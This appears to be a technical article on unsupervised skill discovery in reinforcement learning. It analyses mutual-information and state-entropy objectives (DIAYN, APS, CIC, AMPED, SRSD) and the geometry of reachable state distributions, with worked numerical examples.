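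The results from Campos and colleagues' own mazes are harder to interpret. Ten skills could plausibly occupy separate parts of a single room, which would bring the mutual information close to its maximum, but the plots do not show how close the agents came. EDL's success in these mazes does not settle the question either, because a fixed, even distribution of states corrects an estimate but also adds a preference for wide coverage, which is not part of the mutual information of ten skills.

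Viteri and colleagues' theorem about DIAYN also points to a fault in the objective, since it concerns agents that have maximised that objective exactly. But they define exploration as gathering evidence about an unknown environment rather than visiting many states, so the theorem doesn't show how many states these agents visit. It also doesn't describe what agents do during training.

Which explanation applies depends largely on the number of skills and on what counts as a state. With many skills and only final states counting, the agent must cover many states to maximize the objective, but its limited data hinders it. With few skills, removing the pessimism about new states would let the agent explore, but the objective would give it no reason to keep visiting the states it found. Recent methods therefore still add a separate incentive to explore. *Unsupervised Skill Discovery through Skill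 Regions Differentiation* (2025) rewards skills for visiting different regions and gives each skill an exploration bonus within its own. The bonus resembles one based on visit counts, although the theory behind it assumes a finite set of states and the method handles only a discrete set of skills. Contrastive methods, which *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* builds on, instead estimate state entropy and reward it directly.

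## What happens when state entropy is estimated and rewarded separately?

When state entropy is estimated separately, the agent gets an immediate reward for reaching unfamiliar states, which the log-ratio reward doesn't provide. The designer then has to weight this reward relative to the reward for distinct skills, and unless the two weights are equal, the total is no longer the mutual information. Methods with a separate entropy reward have done well on benchmarks, but reaching a wide range of states doesn't always help an agent learn what it needs.

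### Measuring entropy by distance

A state is rare if few other visited states lie close to it. Nearest-neighbour estimators use this fact to estimate entropy without a density model. Suppose an agent has recorded n states, each described by d numbers, and R is the distance from one of them to its k-th nearest neighbour. A ball of radius R around that state holds about k of the n states, so the probability density there is roughly

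p(s) ≈ k / (n c Rᵈ)

where c Rᵈ is the volume of the ball. Entropy is the average of −log p(s), which gives

H(S) ≈ d × (average of log R) + constant

The constant depends on n, k and d but not on where the agent has been, so the agent can raise the estimate only by spreading its states further apart.

Liu and Abbeel (2021), in *APS*, turn the estimate into a reward for each step, using a formula from their earlier method, APT:

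r = log [1 + (1/k) Σⱼ ‖h − hⱼ‖ᵈ]

Here h is a learned description of the state the agent has just reached, and h₁ to h_k are its k nearest neighbours in a batch of past experience. Averaging over all k neighbours makes training more stable than using only the k-th.

Suppose an agent on a line has visited positions 1, 2, 3, 4 and 12, and k is 2. The two nearest neighbours of position 2 are each 1 unit away, so the reward there is log₂(1 + 1) = 1. The two nearest neighbours of position 12 are 8 and 9 units away, so the reward there is log₂(1 + 8.5) ≈ 3.25. Once the agent has also visited positions 11 and 13, the reward at position 12 falls to 1.

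The estimated log-ratio reward would be about zero on the first visit to position 12. The distance-based reward is highest on that visit and falls as visited states accumulate nearby.

The drawback is that entropy depends on how the agent describes its states. Doubling every number in a d-dimensional description raises H(S) by d bits, even though the agent visits the same states as before. It also raises H(S|Z) by d bits, so the mutual information doesn't change if both terms use the same description and have equal weight. If the agent estimates the two terms separately, the changes may not cancel.

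### What the weights decide

Giving the two terms of the forward form different weights produces the objective

H(S) − b H(S|Z)

where b sets how strongly the agent avoids spreading out within a skill. The table gives the exact scores, in bits, for the three arrangements of four skills on the 16-cell grid.

| Arrangement | b = 0 | b = 0.5 | b = 1 | b = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: one cell each | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
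| B: one quadrant each | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| C: whole grid each | 4 | 2 | 0 | −4 |

The objective equals the mutual information only when b = 1, and the quadrants and the single cells then tie. With b = 0.5, the quadrants score one bit higher than the single cells. With b = 2, they score two bits lower. With b = 0, the objective is plain state entropy, so four identical skills that each roam the whole grid score as high as four distinct skills that cover it together.

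Rearranging the objective shows what b does:

H(S) − b H(S|Z) = b I(S;Z) + (1 − b) H(S)

For b between 0 and 1, the agent maximises a mixture of mutual information and state entropy. When b is above 1, the weight on state entropy is negative, so covering more states lowers the objective unless it makes the skills more distinct. The mixture also removes the ceiling that makes A score as well as B, because H(S) can keep growing after the mutual information reaches its maximum of log N.

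On this grid, B scores as high as four skills can for any b between 0 and 1, because it maximises both parts of the mixture. In other environments, the best behaviour changes with b. In the earlier example, where one action leads to state 1 and another leads to state 2 or 3 at random, the agent maximises mutual information by choosing the second action half the time. Setting b to 0.5 raises this share to about 59%, and setting b to zero raises it to two-thirds, which makes all three states equally likely.

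### APS adds entropy to a reverse-form reward

APS (Active Pretraining with Successor Features) combines the APT reward with VISR, an earlier skill-discovery method. Each skill is a unit vector w, and a network maps each state s to another unit vector, φ(s). Both vectors have five components in the Atari experiments. The reward for following the skill is the inner product φ(s)·w, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

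Liu and Abbeel derive this reward by modelling p(s|w) with a von Mises-Fisher distribution, which is roughly a bell curve on a sphere. Its logarithm is φ(s)·w plus a constant. The inner product is symmetric, so it can also represent log q(w|s). VISR, a reverse-form method, uses this reward. APS uses the same reward and adds the entropy reward, although Liu and Abbeel present APS as a switch to the forward form.

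The total reward is the sum of the entropy reward and the skill reward, with no explicit weight, but their different ranges weight them implicitly. Vectors of length 1 are at most 2 units apart, so with five dimensions the entropy reward ranges from 0 to ln(1 + 2⁵), or about 3.5 nats. The skill reward ranges only from −1 to 1.

A second network predicts the successor features, the discounted sum of the vectors φ(s) that the agent will encounter under each skill. This helps when the agent is given a task, because it can use linear regression to find the vector w whose inner product with φ(s) best matches the task's rewards, and then run the skill for that vector.

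Liu and Abbeel trained APS on Atari games for 250 million steps without rewards, then for 100,000 steps (just under two hours of play) with them. The agent used up to 40,000 of these later steps to find w and the other 60,000 to fine-tune its policy. The table shows scores on 26 games for controlled versions of the methods, where 0% is random play and 100% is an expert human.

| Method | Fine-tuning | Mean score | Median score |
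|---|---|---|---|
| APS | yes | 99.0% | 58.8% |
| VISR | yes | 69.0% | 31.9% |
| APS | no | 81.4% | 49.2% |
| APT | no | 58.2% | 19.9% |

Comparing the first two rows comes closest to isolating the effect of the entropy reward, which raised the mean by 30 percentage points and the median by 27. The last two rows suggest that the skills also matter, but that comparison puts APT at a disadvantage because it has no task vector to adjust. With fine-tuning, APT scored a mean of 69.6% and a median of 47.5% in the main comparison. APS ran five times per game, and the other methods in the table above ran only three times.

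Liu and Abbeel also trained one method on data collected by another. On games that require exploration, APT trained on data from APS did much better than APS trained on data from APT, so part of the advantage of APS comes from the states it visits. They conclude that the two rewards improve each other.

The difference between the two rewards is clearer in a small grid world where the agent had to fetch a key to open a passage to its goal. With one key and one passage, VISR succeeded more often than APT, possibly because it could adapt faster to the task. With two keys and two passages, APT did far better, because VISR did not explore enough. Neither these tests nor the Atari experiments included DIAYN.

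### CIC and the entropy it counts twice

Contrastive Intrinsic Control (CIC), the method of Laskin and colleagues, also rewards distance to nearest neighbours, but it learns to recognise skills by comparison. A network gives a score f(τ,z) to each pair of a transition τ, meaning a state and its successor, and a skill z. The score is the cosine of the angle between a learned vector for the transition and one for the skill, divided by a constant. Training raises the score of the true pair compared with those of other transitions in a batch of N:

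I(τ;Z) ≥ E[f(τ,z) − log (1/N) Σⱼ exp f(τⱼ,z)]

The true transition is one of the N in the sum, so the estimate cannot exceed log N, which is 10 bits for a batch of 1,024. Laskin and colleagues then use the bracketed expression as log q(τ|z), which represents −H(τ|Z) in the forward form, and combine it with a nearest-neighbour estimate of H(τ).

The bracketed expression already contains a comparison with the average transition, however, and estimates the whole mutual information. Adding state entropy to it gives

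I(τ;Z) + H(τ) = 2H(τ) − H(τ|Z)

which is twice the objective with b = 0.5. With accurate scores, large batches and single cells in place of transitions, arrangement A would earn 4 bits. *Skill-Based Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Reward Matching* (2022) presents the sum as a lower bound on the mutual information. That can't hold in general, since the mutual information in arrangement A is only 2 bits. The extra weight on coverage may well be useful, but it comes from outside the mutual information.

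The actual weight is harder to determine because Laskin and colleagues estimate entropy only up to a constant factor. Their formula averages log ‖h − h*‖ over the neighbours h* and omits the factor d, the number of dimensions. They don't need the exact value because the agent only has to increase entropy.

The reward is also described in two ways. The account of the method recommends rewarding entropy alone and using the contrastive term only to train the description h, as the simplest version that performs well. In a diagram's caption, the reward is the sum of both terms after scaling. If the agent receives only the entropy reward, b is zero and nothing in the reward directly requires the skills to differ. The contrastive term would still affect the reward indirectly, because it determines which transitions count as far apart.

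Laskin and colleagues tested CIC on the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark (URLB), which has 12 tasks for a two-legged walker, a four-legged robot and a robot arm. After training without task rewards, the agent had 100,000 steps on each task and used the first 4,000 to choose a skill. All methods used the same underlying learning algorithm. CIC scored 79% higher than APS, the next-best skill-discovery method, and 18% higher than ProtoRL, which maximises state entropy without discovering skills. These figures use the interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the results, over ten runs per task.

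APS already had an entropy reward, so the 79% gain must come from something else. Laskin and colleagues credit contrastive training and the ability to use larger skill vectors. CIC performed best with skill vectors of 64 numbers, while they put the limit for APS at 10. The smaller lead over ProtoRL suggests that an agent can get much of the benefit on this benchmark from state entropy without any skills.

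A separate test used two versions of a one-legged hopper environment. In the standard version, an episode ends when the hopper falls. DIAYN scored higher there than a curiosity method, which rewards errors in predicting the next state, but an agent that received a reward of 1 for every step did better than both. In the other version, every episode lasted 1,000 steps whether or not the hopper fell. DIAYN and the constant reward then both scored close to zero, while the curiosity method did not. Ending episodes early had indirectly rewarded the agent for staying upright, so DIAYN's success in the standard version is weak evidence that its objective leads to useful movement.

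### Balancing coverage against distinct skills

*AMPED* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, 2025) measured how often the gradients of the two rewards conflict. A reward's gradient is the direction of change in the network's parameters that raises that reward fastest. Two gradients conflict when their inner product is negative, which means that a small step along one lowers the other reward. The gradients conflicted in 99.97% of sampled cases for both the walker and the four-legged robot, and in 78% for the robot arm.

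The two goals are compatible despite such conflicts, since arrangement B achieves both. The conflicts mean only that improving one reward from the current policy tends to lower the other. For example, a skill may have to cross another skill's territory to expand into unused space.

AMPED handles conflicts by projection. If the exploration gradient g_e conflicts with the skill gradient g_s, the method can replace g_e with

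g_e′ = g_e − [(g_e·g_s) / ‖g_s‖²] g_s

This removes the part of g_e that works against g_s. AMPED then updates the policy along the sum of g_e′ and g_s. At each update, AMPED chooses at random which of the two gradients to project.

Suppose the exploration gradient g_e is (2, 0) and the skill gradient g_s is (−1, 1), with an inner product of −2. Projecting g_e gives (1, 1), and adding g_s gives an update of (0, 2). A small step along this update improves the skill reward and leaves the exploration reward unchanged. Projecting g_s instead gives (0, 1) and an update of (2, 1), which improves exploration but slightly lowers the skill reward. With a small step, each update is sure to improve only the reward whose gradient was not projected. The probability of projecting one gradient rather than the other acts as another weight, so the designer still has to set the balance between the rewards.

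The exploration reward in AMPED adds random network distillation to nearest-neighbour entropy. Computing distances to every past state would be too slow, so the entropy estimate uses only the 5,000 most recent ones. To account for older states, random network distillation trains one network to imitate another that has fixed random weights. The imitation error serves as the bonus, and it is larger for unfamiliar states.

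For the skill reward, Cho and colleagues maximise the mutual information between two states visited under the same skill, an idea from an earlier method called BeCL. States from one skill then cluster together and move away from states of other skills. According to Cho and colleagues, the BeCL work shows that maximising this quantity far enough also increases state entropy, which would make a separate entropy reward unnecessary. In their own test with six skills in a square maze, however, BeCL separated the skills strongly but left noticeable gaps between them.

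Cho and colleagues report that AMPED beat seven other methods on URLB, including DIAYN, CIC and APT, and achieved both high coverage and well-separated skills in mazes. AMPED also trains a selector that chooses a skill at every step of a later task, so its lead on URLB doesn't measure the effect of projection alone. Tests that removed one component at a time indicated that the entropy reward, random network distillation, projection and the selector each contributed.

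### Choosing which behaviours count

An entropy reward gives credit for any unfamiliar behaviour, even if it is useless or dangerous. *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* keeps the contrastive forward form because of its strong results on URLB, but adds a reward for behaviour that people consider relevant. In its method, SRSD, a person labels short clips of the agent's behaviour as a relevant type, such as running or jumping, or as irrelevant. A classifier then learns to predict these labels.

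The total reward is

r = r_entropy + r_skill + w r_relevance

The first two parts come from nearest-neighbour distances and the contrastive network, as in CIC. The weight w grows from 0 to 1 as the agent collects its allowance of labels, so the agent explores freely at first. Part of each skill vector specifies one of the relevant types, and r_relevance is the log-probability the classifier assigns to that type. SRSD divides the skills equally among the types so that they don't all converge on the easiest one.

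The relevance reward has the same structure as the reverse-form reward log q(z|s), because the agent receives it for behaviour from which a classifier can recognise part of the skill. DIAYN trains its discriminator on whatever the skills happen to do, so any detectable difference can earn a reward. SRSD instead trains its classifier on human categories, so small differences within a category don't help the agent earn the reward. SRSD therefore combines an explicit coverage term with a reverse-form term that restricts which differences are rewarded.

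The paper reports that its method outperformed CIC, ComSD and a method based on human preferences, both on URLB tasks and in the variety of relevant behaviours. The experiments used simulated labels instead of labels from real people, so they don't show how well the method works when judgements are inconsistent or mistaken.

### When coverage misses the information

Cho and colleagues justify maximising state entropy by citing an earlier result that spreading evenly over states minimises the worst-case loss on an unknown later task. This is a good reason to seek coverage if any state might be the goal, but it is less convincing if the agent mainly needs to learn how its environment works.

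Viteri and colleagues construct an environment with three states where the two aims conflict. The agent begins in a start state and doesn't know which of two possible worlds it is in. It can choose between two actions, TEST and RANDOM. TEST leads to state 0 in one world and state 1 in the other, so it reveals which world the agent is in. RANDOM leads to either state with equal probability in both worlds, so it reveals nothing. The agent can never leave the state it reaches.

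If the agent chooses TEST with probability p, its state entropy in either world is

H = h(γ) + γ h((1 + p)/2)

where h(x) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability x, and γ is the discount factor. The entropy is highest when p is zero. With γ = 0.9, always choosing RANDOM gives 1.37 bits and always choosing TEST gives 0.47. An agent that maximises state entropy therefore tosses the coin and never learns which world it is in, even with exact probabilities and perfect optimisation.

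This result depends on calculating entropy separately in each world. If a designer pooled the states from both worlds, TEST would also lead to each state half the time, so the two actions would tie and the agent would still have no reason to prefer the informative one.

In the paper's five-state example for DIAYN, the limit of 1/2 mentioned earlier comes from having to keep two skills distinct. From the start state, the action READ leads to one of two states, depending on which world is real. Two other actions lead to labelled states, L₀ and L₁, in both worlds. The agent again stays wherever it arrives. It earns the full bit of mutual information only if the two skills never end in the same state. In a given world READ always leads to the same state, so at most one skill can use it. The agent runs each skill half the time, so it takes READ at most half the time.

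The agent may never choose READ. It scores just as high if one skill always goes to L₀ and the other to L₁, because all three actions remain available in every state and the skills can act completely at random after they arrive. Rewarding state entropy would not raise the limit in this example either. Three final states are reachable in each world, so an agent that spreads evenly over them chooses READ only a third of the time.

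Rewarding information about the environment directly can avoid the problem. Viteri and colleagues compare how well policies explore by whether the evidence from one could reproduce what another would have observed. They prove that if there are finitely many possible worlds, each with some prior probability, a policy that explores strictly better by this criterion always yields more total information about which world is real.

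### State entropy and success in trained agents

Joseph, Fechner and colleagues (2026), in *CIG*, provide evidence from training. Their method, Conditional Information Gain, trains several models to predict the next state and rewards the agent for going where the models disagree. It also subtracts the part of the disagreement that earlier steps of the same imagined path already cover. For two steps, the reward for the second is

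r₂ = log [K₂₂ + c − K₁₂² / (K₁₁ + c)]

Here K₁₁ and K₂₂ measure the disagreement at each step, K₁₂ measures how much the two disagreements overlap, and c is the noise level. If both steps have a disagreement of 4 and the noise is 1, the expression in brackets is 5 when there is no overlap and 1.8 when the second step repeats the first exactly.

Joseph and colleagues compared CIG with six other exploration rewards, including APT's nearest-neighbour reward. They used three grid-world tasks in which agents had to use objects in a certain order, and ran each task with and without a distractor that produced random observations in response to the agent's actions. They also measured the entropy of each agent's visits, meaning how evenly it spread them over the cells within an episode. APT and E3B, which rewards novelty within an episode, had the highest entropy, but E3B completed among the fewest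 tasks in every setting. CIG had lower entropy than either but completed the most tasks in five of the six settings, with APT close behind in one of those five.

The exception was a maze with obstacles and no distractor, where APT succeeded about twice as often as CIG. Joseph and colleagues explain that the objects in this maze were spread over many places, so uniform coverage happened to suit the task. APT lost this advantage in the version with the distractor, where it still had the highest entropy, about 2.75, but almost never succeeded. A nearest-neighbour reward treats every new random observation as an unfamiliar state, whereas models trained on enough noise stop differing in their predictions about it.

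Other tasks showed that rewarding entropy doesn't even guarantee coverage of the states that matter to the designer. In a maze, the simulated ant never got far beyond the starting area with APT but covered the whole maze with CIG. In a puzzle with nine buttons, APT found about as many different configurations as CIG but pressed the buttons roughly ten times as often, and many of the presses led back to configurations it had already seen.

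These agents did not learn skills, and the entropy figures describe single episodes in three tasks. In the forward form, H(S) pools the states of all skills, so skills that each have low entropy could still cover the environment together. Joseph and colleagues therefore don't test the forward form as a whole. Their results apply more directly to the nearest-neighbour reward that APS, CIC, AMPED and SRSD all use to estimate H(S).

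## Where do the best skills lie among the reachable state distributions?

When every probability is exact and the number of skills is unlimited, the skills that maximise mutual information lie at corners of the set of state distributions the agent can produce. They often occupy only a few of those corners, and a later task may require behaviour at another. Eysenbach and colleagues show this in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* by treating each policy as a point in space and working out which points the objective selects. Their results concern I(S;Z) itself, so they apply equally to the forward and reverse forms.

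### The reachable set

In an environment with |S| states, a state distribution is a list of |S| probabilities, or a point in |S|-dimensional space. The reachable set contains only the distributions that some policy can produce. For example, an agent that starts every episode in one corner of a grid cannot spend all its time in the opposite corner, so that distribution is outside the set.

Linear constraints define this set. Let ρ(s,a) be the share of its time that the agent spends in state s taking action a, with later steps discounted as before, and let p₀ be the distribution of starting states. Every policy satisfies

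Σ_a′ ρ(s′,a′) = (1 − γ) p₀(s′) + γ Σ_{s,a} p(s′|s,a) ρ(s,a)

for every state s′, and no ρ(s,a) is negative. The left side is the share of time spent in s′. The right side adds up the two ways of being there, starting in s′ or arriving from another state. With finitely many states and actions, the solutions form a convex polytope, a shape with flat faces and a finite number of corners, like a triangle or a cube. Adding up the actions in each state turns this into a polytope of state distributions.

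"Convex" means that any mixture of two reachable distributions is also reachable. An agent can produce a mixture by tossing a weighted coin at the start of each episode and following policy 1 with probability λ and policy 2 otherwise. It can also do so without the coin, using a single policy that imitates policy 1 in state s with probability

λ(s) = λ p₁(s) / [λ p₁(s) + (1 − λ) p₂(s)]

where p₁ and p₂ are the two state distributions. The agent then imitates each policy mostly in the states that this policy visits often.

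A vertex is a corner of the reachable set, a distribution that is not a mixture of other reachable ones. Each vertex comes from at least one deterministic policy, which always takes the same action in a given state. There are |A|^|S| deterministic policies, where |A| is the number of actions and |S| the number of states, so there are at most that many vertices. With ten states and four actions, there are at most 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 vertices.

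### An environment with three actions

A small example makes it possible to calculate everything. An agent has three states and three actions, A, B and C. Each action leads to the next state with the same probabilities whatever the current state is:

| Action | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.36 |

Suppose p(s|z) is the long-run average state distribution, the limit as γ approaches 1, so the starting state doesn't matter. An agent that always takes action A has the first row as its state distribution. An agent that varies its actions has a mixture of the rows, weighted by how often it takes each action. The reachable set is therefore a triangle with vertices A, B and C.

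There are 3³ = 27 deterministic policies here but only three vertices. For instance, an agent that takes action A in state 1 and action B elsewhere ends up taking A a third of the time. Its state distribution lies on the edge between A and B, a third of the way from B to A.

Different policies can also produce the same state distribution. Choosing A or B with equal probability in every state gives (0.45, 0.45, 0.10), the midpoint of the edge. Choosing A with probability 8/9 in state 1, 1/9 in state 2 and 1/2 in state 3 gives the same distribution. The formula for λ(s) yields this second policy when λ is 1/2.

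### Every vertex is best for some reward

If a later task gives a reward r(s) in each state, a policy's average reward is

Σ_s p(s) r(s)

Expected reward is linear in the state distribution, so a mixture's expected reward is the weighted average of its components' expected rewards and can't exceed the highest of them. At least one vertex is therefore optimal for every reward that depends only on the state, though other points may tie with it. For example, if the agent earns 1 in states 1 and 2 and nothing in state 3, A and B both earn 0.9, and so does every mixture of the two.

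Conversely, every vertex is optimal for some reward, because a flat surface can always separate one vertex of a convex polytope from the others. A is best for a reward in state 1, B for a reward in state 2, and C for a reward in state 3. With the reward in state 3, C earns 0.36, while A, B and all their mixtures earn only 0.1.

These two facts lead Eysenbach and colleagues to define the vertex discovery problem, which is to find the smallest set of policies that includes at least one for every vertex. An agent with such a set would have an optimal policy for any reward that depends only on states. This also holds for rewards that depend on actions if the state includes the previous action.

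### Why the best skills are vertices

The proof uses mutual information written as the average divergence of the skills from their average:

I(S;Z) = Σ_z p(z) D(p(·|z)‖p)

Suppose that one skill z is not at a vertex. Its state distribution is then a mixture of vertices v₁, v₂ and so on, with weights λ₁, λ₂ and so on. Replace it with several skills, one at each of these vertices, and give the skill at vᵢ the probability p(z)λᵢ. The average state distribution stays the same, so H(S) doesn't change. But an observer who knows the new skill knows more about the state, so H(S|Z) falls. The mutual information rises by

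p(z) Σᵢ λᵢ D(vᵢ‖p(·|z))

which is positive unless the skill was already at a vertex. A set of skills that includes a mixture therefore cannot be optimal.

In the three-action environment, suppose the agent has three equally likely skills, one at A, one at B and one at the midpoint between them. The average of their state distributions is the midpoint. A and B are each 0.447 bits from that average and the third skill is zero bits from it, so the mutual information is 0.298 bits. Dividing the third skill's probability equally between A and B raises the mutual information to 0.447 bits.

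The argument assumes that the agent can add labels and choose their probabilities freely. Eysenbach and colleagues make this assumption by treating every possible policy as a candidate skill, so learning consists only of choosing p(z). The lemma is therefore consistent with the tie between single cells and quadrants in the 16-cell grid. A quadrant is a mixture of single cells, but an agent with only four labels cannot split four quadrants into 16 skills.

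### Equally far from the average, and none farther

The vertex lemma leaves open which vertices an optimal set contains. To find out, suppose the agent shifts a small share ε of its skill prior from skill z to skill z′. The mutual information changes by about

ε [D(p(·|z′)‖p) − D(p(·|z)‖p)]

so the shift pays off if z′ lies farther from the average. At the optimum, no such shift can help. All the skills in use must therefore be equally far from the average state distribution, and no other reachable distribution can be farther away. Since mutual information is the average of these distances, the common distance equals the mutual information.

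In information theory, the same condition identifies the best way to use a communication channel. A channel turns an input symbol into an output symbol with known probabilities, and its capacity is the highest mutual information between input and output that any distribution over inputs can achieve. Here the skill is the input and the state is the output. *Intrinsic Capacity* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2017) takes the condition from Robert Gallager's 1968 textbook and states that it is both necessary and sufficient, so an agent whose skills meet it has found the global optimum, not just a local one.

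By this condition, an optimal agent in the three-action example never uses C. Using A and B half the time each gives an average state distribution of (0.45, 0.45, 0.10). A and B each lie 0.447 bits from that average, but C lies only 0.350 bits from it. Moving a small share ε of the prior to C would therefore reduce the mutual information by about 0.097ε bits.

The table shows what happens when the agent uses C anyway and divides the remaining probability equally between A and B.

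| Probability of C | State entropy | State entropy given the skill | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.369 bits | 0.922 bits | 0.447 bits |
| 10% | 1.420 bits | 0.988 bits | 0.432 bits |
| 20% | 1.463 bits | 1.054 bits | 0.409 bits |
| 1/3 | 1.508 bits | 1.142 bits | 0.366 bits |

Adding C spreads the agent's states more evenly, but the states C reaches are hard to predict. Their entropy is 1.583 bits, compared with 0.922 for A or B, so adding C raises the conditional entropy more than the state entropy. With equal weights, A and B are each 0.488 bits from the new average and C is only 0.120 bits from it, which again favours moving probability away from C.

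The optimal prior would give C a positive probability if C were slightly more distinctive. If the action led to state 3 with probability 0.4 instead of 0.36, and to the other two states with probability 0.3 each, C would lie 0.449 bits from the average of A and B, and its prior probability would be only about 0.1%. This threshold has little to do with how useful C is for a later task. For a reward in state 3, C is the best policy in both versions of the example.

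The optimal average is like the centre of the smallest circle around a triangle, because it minimises the distance to the farthest reachable distribution. That circle touches all three corners if every angle is acute, but only two if one angle is obtuse. Eysenbach and colleagues compare finding the optimal average to choosing a site for a facility so that its most distant customer is as close as possible. The analogy with a circle is loose, since KL divergence depends on the order of its arguments and the "circle" is not round.

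The average is also unique, even when several sets of skills are optimal. *Empirical distribution of good channel codes with non-vanishing error probability (extended version)* (2013) uses this property for channels in general. If two optimal priors had different averages, the agent could choose between the priors with a coin toss. The conditional entropy would then be the average of its values under the two priors, but the state entropy would be higher than the average of its two values, so the mutual information would exceed the supposed maximum.

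*No input symbol should occur more frequently than 1-1/e* (2012) proves that an optimal distribution gives every input a probability below 1 − 1/e, about 63%. This limit applies to skills in any environment where the mutual information can be above zero, so one skill can't take up nearly all of the agent's time.

### At most as many distinct skills as states

The equal-distance condition limits how many different skills an optimal agent uses. The average state distribution consists of |S| probabilities that add up to one, so |S| − 1 of them are free. The common distance is one more unknown, for a total of |S|. Each skill in use adds one equation, which sets its distance from the average equal to the common distance. With |S| skills, there are as many equations as unknowns, so another skill would satisfy its equation only by coincidence.

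Eysenbach and colleagues rule out such coincidences by assuming that the vertices are not "concyclic", meaning that no more than |S| of them lie at the same KL divergence from a common point. Under this assumption, an agent that maximises mutual information learns at most |S| distinct skills. Similarly, three corners of a polygon in the plane fix a circle, and a fourth corner lies on that circle only if the polygon has a special shape.

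Without the condition, more vertices can share the largest distance. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) draw a three-state example with five such vertices in *Task Adaptation from Skills*. Several sets of three skills then achieve the same maximum mutual information, including one in which two skills have nearly the same state distribution. Maximizing mutual information therefore doesn't favor the better-separated set. The three skills must surround the average state distribution, because the average has to be a mixture of them, so Yang and colleagues' statement that any three of the five would do is too broad.

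In channel theory, a version of the bound holds without any regularity condition, because any channel can reach its capacity using no more inputs than it has outputs. The optimal average is a mixture of the skills in use, which all lie in a space of |S| − 1 dimensions, so by Carathéodory's theorem at most |S| of them are enough to form the same mixture. If we keep only those skills, with the weights from the new mixture, the average doesn't change. The remaining skills are therefore still equally far from it, and no reachable distribution is farther away, so the smaller set is also optimal. The concyclic condition is needed only to exclude larger sets that do equally well.

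With ten states and four actions, an agent needs at most ten distinct skills to maximise mutual information, while the reachable set may have as many as 1,048,576 vertices. An optimal set of ten would include only about one in 105,000 of them. This case is extreme, because environments often have far fewer vertices than deterministic policies. The three-action example does, and the optimal skills still miss one of its three vertices. Eysenbach and colleagues conclude that maximising I(S;Z) does not, in general, solve the vertex discovery problem, however many skills the agent may use.

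The paper presents the bound as a correction to the hope that larger or continuous skill spaces would let an agent learn an unlimited number of useful skills. The bound matters less in environments with many states. A simulated robot has a practically infinite number of them, so an agent with 50 labels would run out of labels long before it reached |S| distinct skills. The equal-distance condition is more informative in such cases, because it can exclude a useful behaviour even when labels are plentiful.

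### Duplicate skills under a fixed prior

If the agent has more labels than it needs, a learned prior can give the extra ones zero probability. With a fixed uniform prior, as in DIAYN (Eysenbach et al.), the agent can instead assign several labels to the same behaviour.

Suppose the agent in the three-action environment has three equally likely skills. It could use one for each vertex, or it could learn A twice and B once:

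| Skills | State entropy | State entropy given the skill | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, A, B | 1.325 bits | 0.922 bits | 0.403 bits |
| A, B, C | 1.508 bits | 1.142 bits | 0.366 bits |
| A, A, C | 1.302 bits | 1.142 bits | 0.160 bits |

The duplicate set scores higher than the set of all three vertices. Because A and B are mirror images, learning B twice and A once also scores 0.403 bits.

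No other set of three skills gives higher mutual information, even if some aren't at vertices. With a fixed prior, mutual information is a convex function of each skill's state distribution, so a mixture never gives a higher value than the best of its components. The agent can therefore move its skills to vertices one at a time without lowering the mutual information. Unlike the splitting argument, this one doesn't rule out ties between skills at vertices and skills elsewhere.

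With a fourth label, the agent can learn A twice and B twice, which removes the loss from the uneven split and gives 0.447 bits, the same as with a free prior. With five labels, three copies of A and two of B give 0.431 bits, while two of A, two of B and one of C give 0.409. Adding labels therefore lets the agent divide its time between A and B more evenly but doesn't lead it to learn C.

This result depends on weighting the two entropies equally. If the objective is H(S) − b H(S|Z), the set A, B, C scores higher than A, A, B when b is below about 0.83. At b = 0.5, A, B, C scores 0.94 bits and A, A, B scores 0.86 bits. A separate reward for state entropy can therefore lead an agent to a vertex that it would abandon if it maximized exact mutual information.

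An agent may learn duplicate skills because its training failed or because duplicates are optimal in its environment. Neither the number of labels nor a discriminator's confusion between some of them distinguishes the two cases. In the set A, A, B, no classifier can tell the two copies of A apart, yet the mutual information is as high as three equally likely skills can make it.

### What the optimum guarantees about coverage

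With a free prior and enough labels, the optimal skills may leave out some vertices, but their average state distribution gives positive probability to every reachable state. Suppose instead that some policy can reach state s and that the optimal skills never visit it. Then the average p(s) is zero, and that policy's divergence from the average is infinite. This contradicts the equal-distance condition, under which no reachable distribution is farther from the average than the skills in use, whose distance is the mutual information and cannot exceed log |S|.

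The condition also sets a minimum for that probability. In the three-action environment, C spends 36% of its time in state 3. If state 3 had a probability below about 8% in the average, C would be more than 0.447 bits from the average. The actual probability is 10%, even though the agent doesn't use C, because A and B occasionally lead to state 3.

For states that are hard to reach, however, the minimum can be extremely small. If no policy can spend more than 1% of its time in some state, and the maximum mutual information is 4 bits, the condition allows that state a probability below 2⁻⁴⁰⁰. A state can also have positive probability without any skill that aims for it. An agent restricted to A and B visits state 3 only by accident, and none of its skills goes there more often than the others.

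The guarantee no longer holds when there are too few skill labels. If four skills each stay in one cell of the 16-cell grid, a skill that stayed in any of the other 12 cells would be infinitely far from the average state distribution, so the equal-distance condition fails. A fifth label would raise the mutual information, but the agent is limited to four.

### Simulated environments and a counterexample with actions

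Eysenbach and colleagues illustrate the lemmas in simulated environments with randomly drawn dynamics and three states, so that every distribution can be drawn as a point in a triangle. In some of these environments, the optimal agent uses three skills, as many as there are states. In another, it uses only two and leaves the remaining vertices of the reachable set unoccupied, as in the three-action example. The skills in use always lie on a curve of equal divergence from the average state distribution. The plots confirm the geometry for exact probabilities, but they don't show whether an agent trained with a learned classifier and limited data would reach the same distributions.

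Including actions in the mutual information, by maximising I((S,A);Z), does not always cover more vertices, even though the same counting argument then allows up to |S| × |A| distinct skills. Eysenbach and colleagues construct a case with three states, four actions and seven candidate skills, whose state distributions form a polytope with six vertices. Maximising either I(S;Z) or I((S,A);Z) covers only three of the six.

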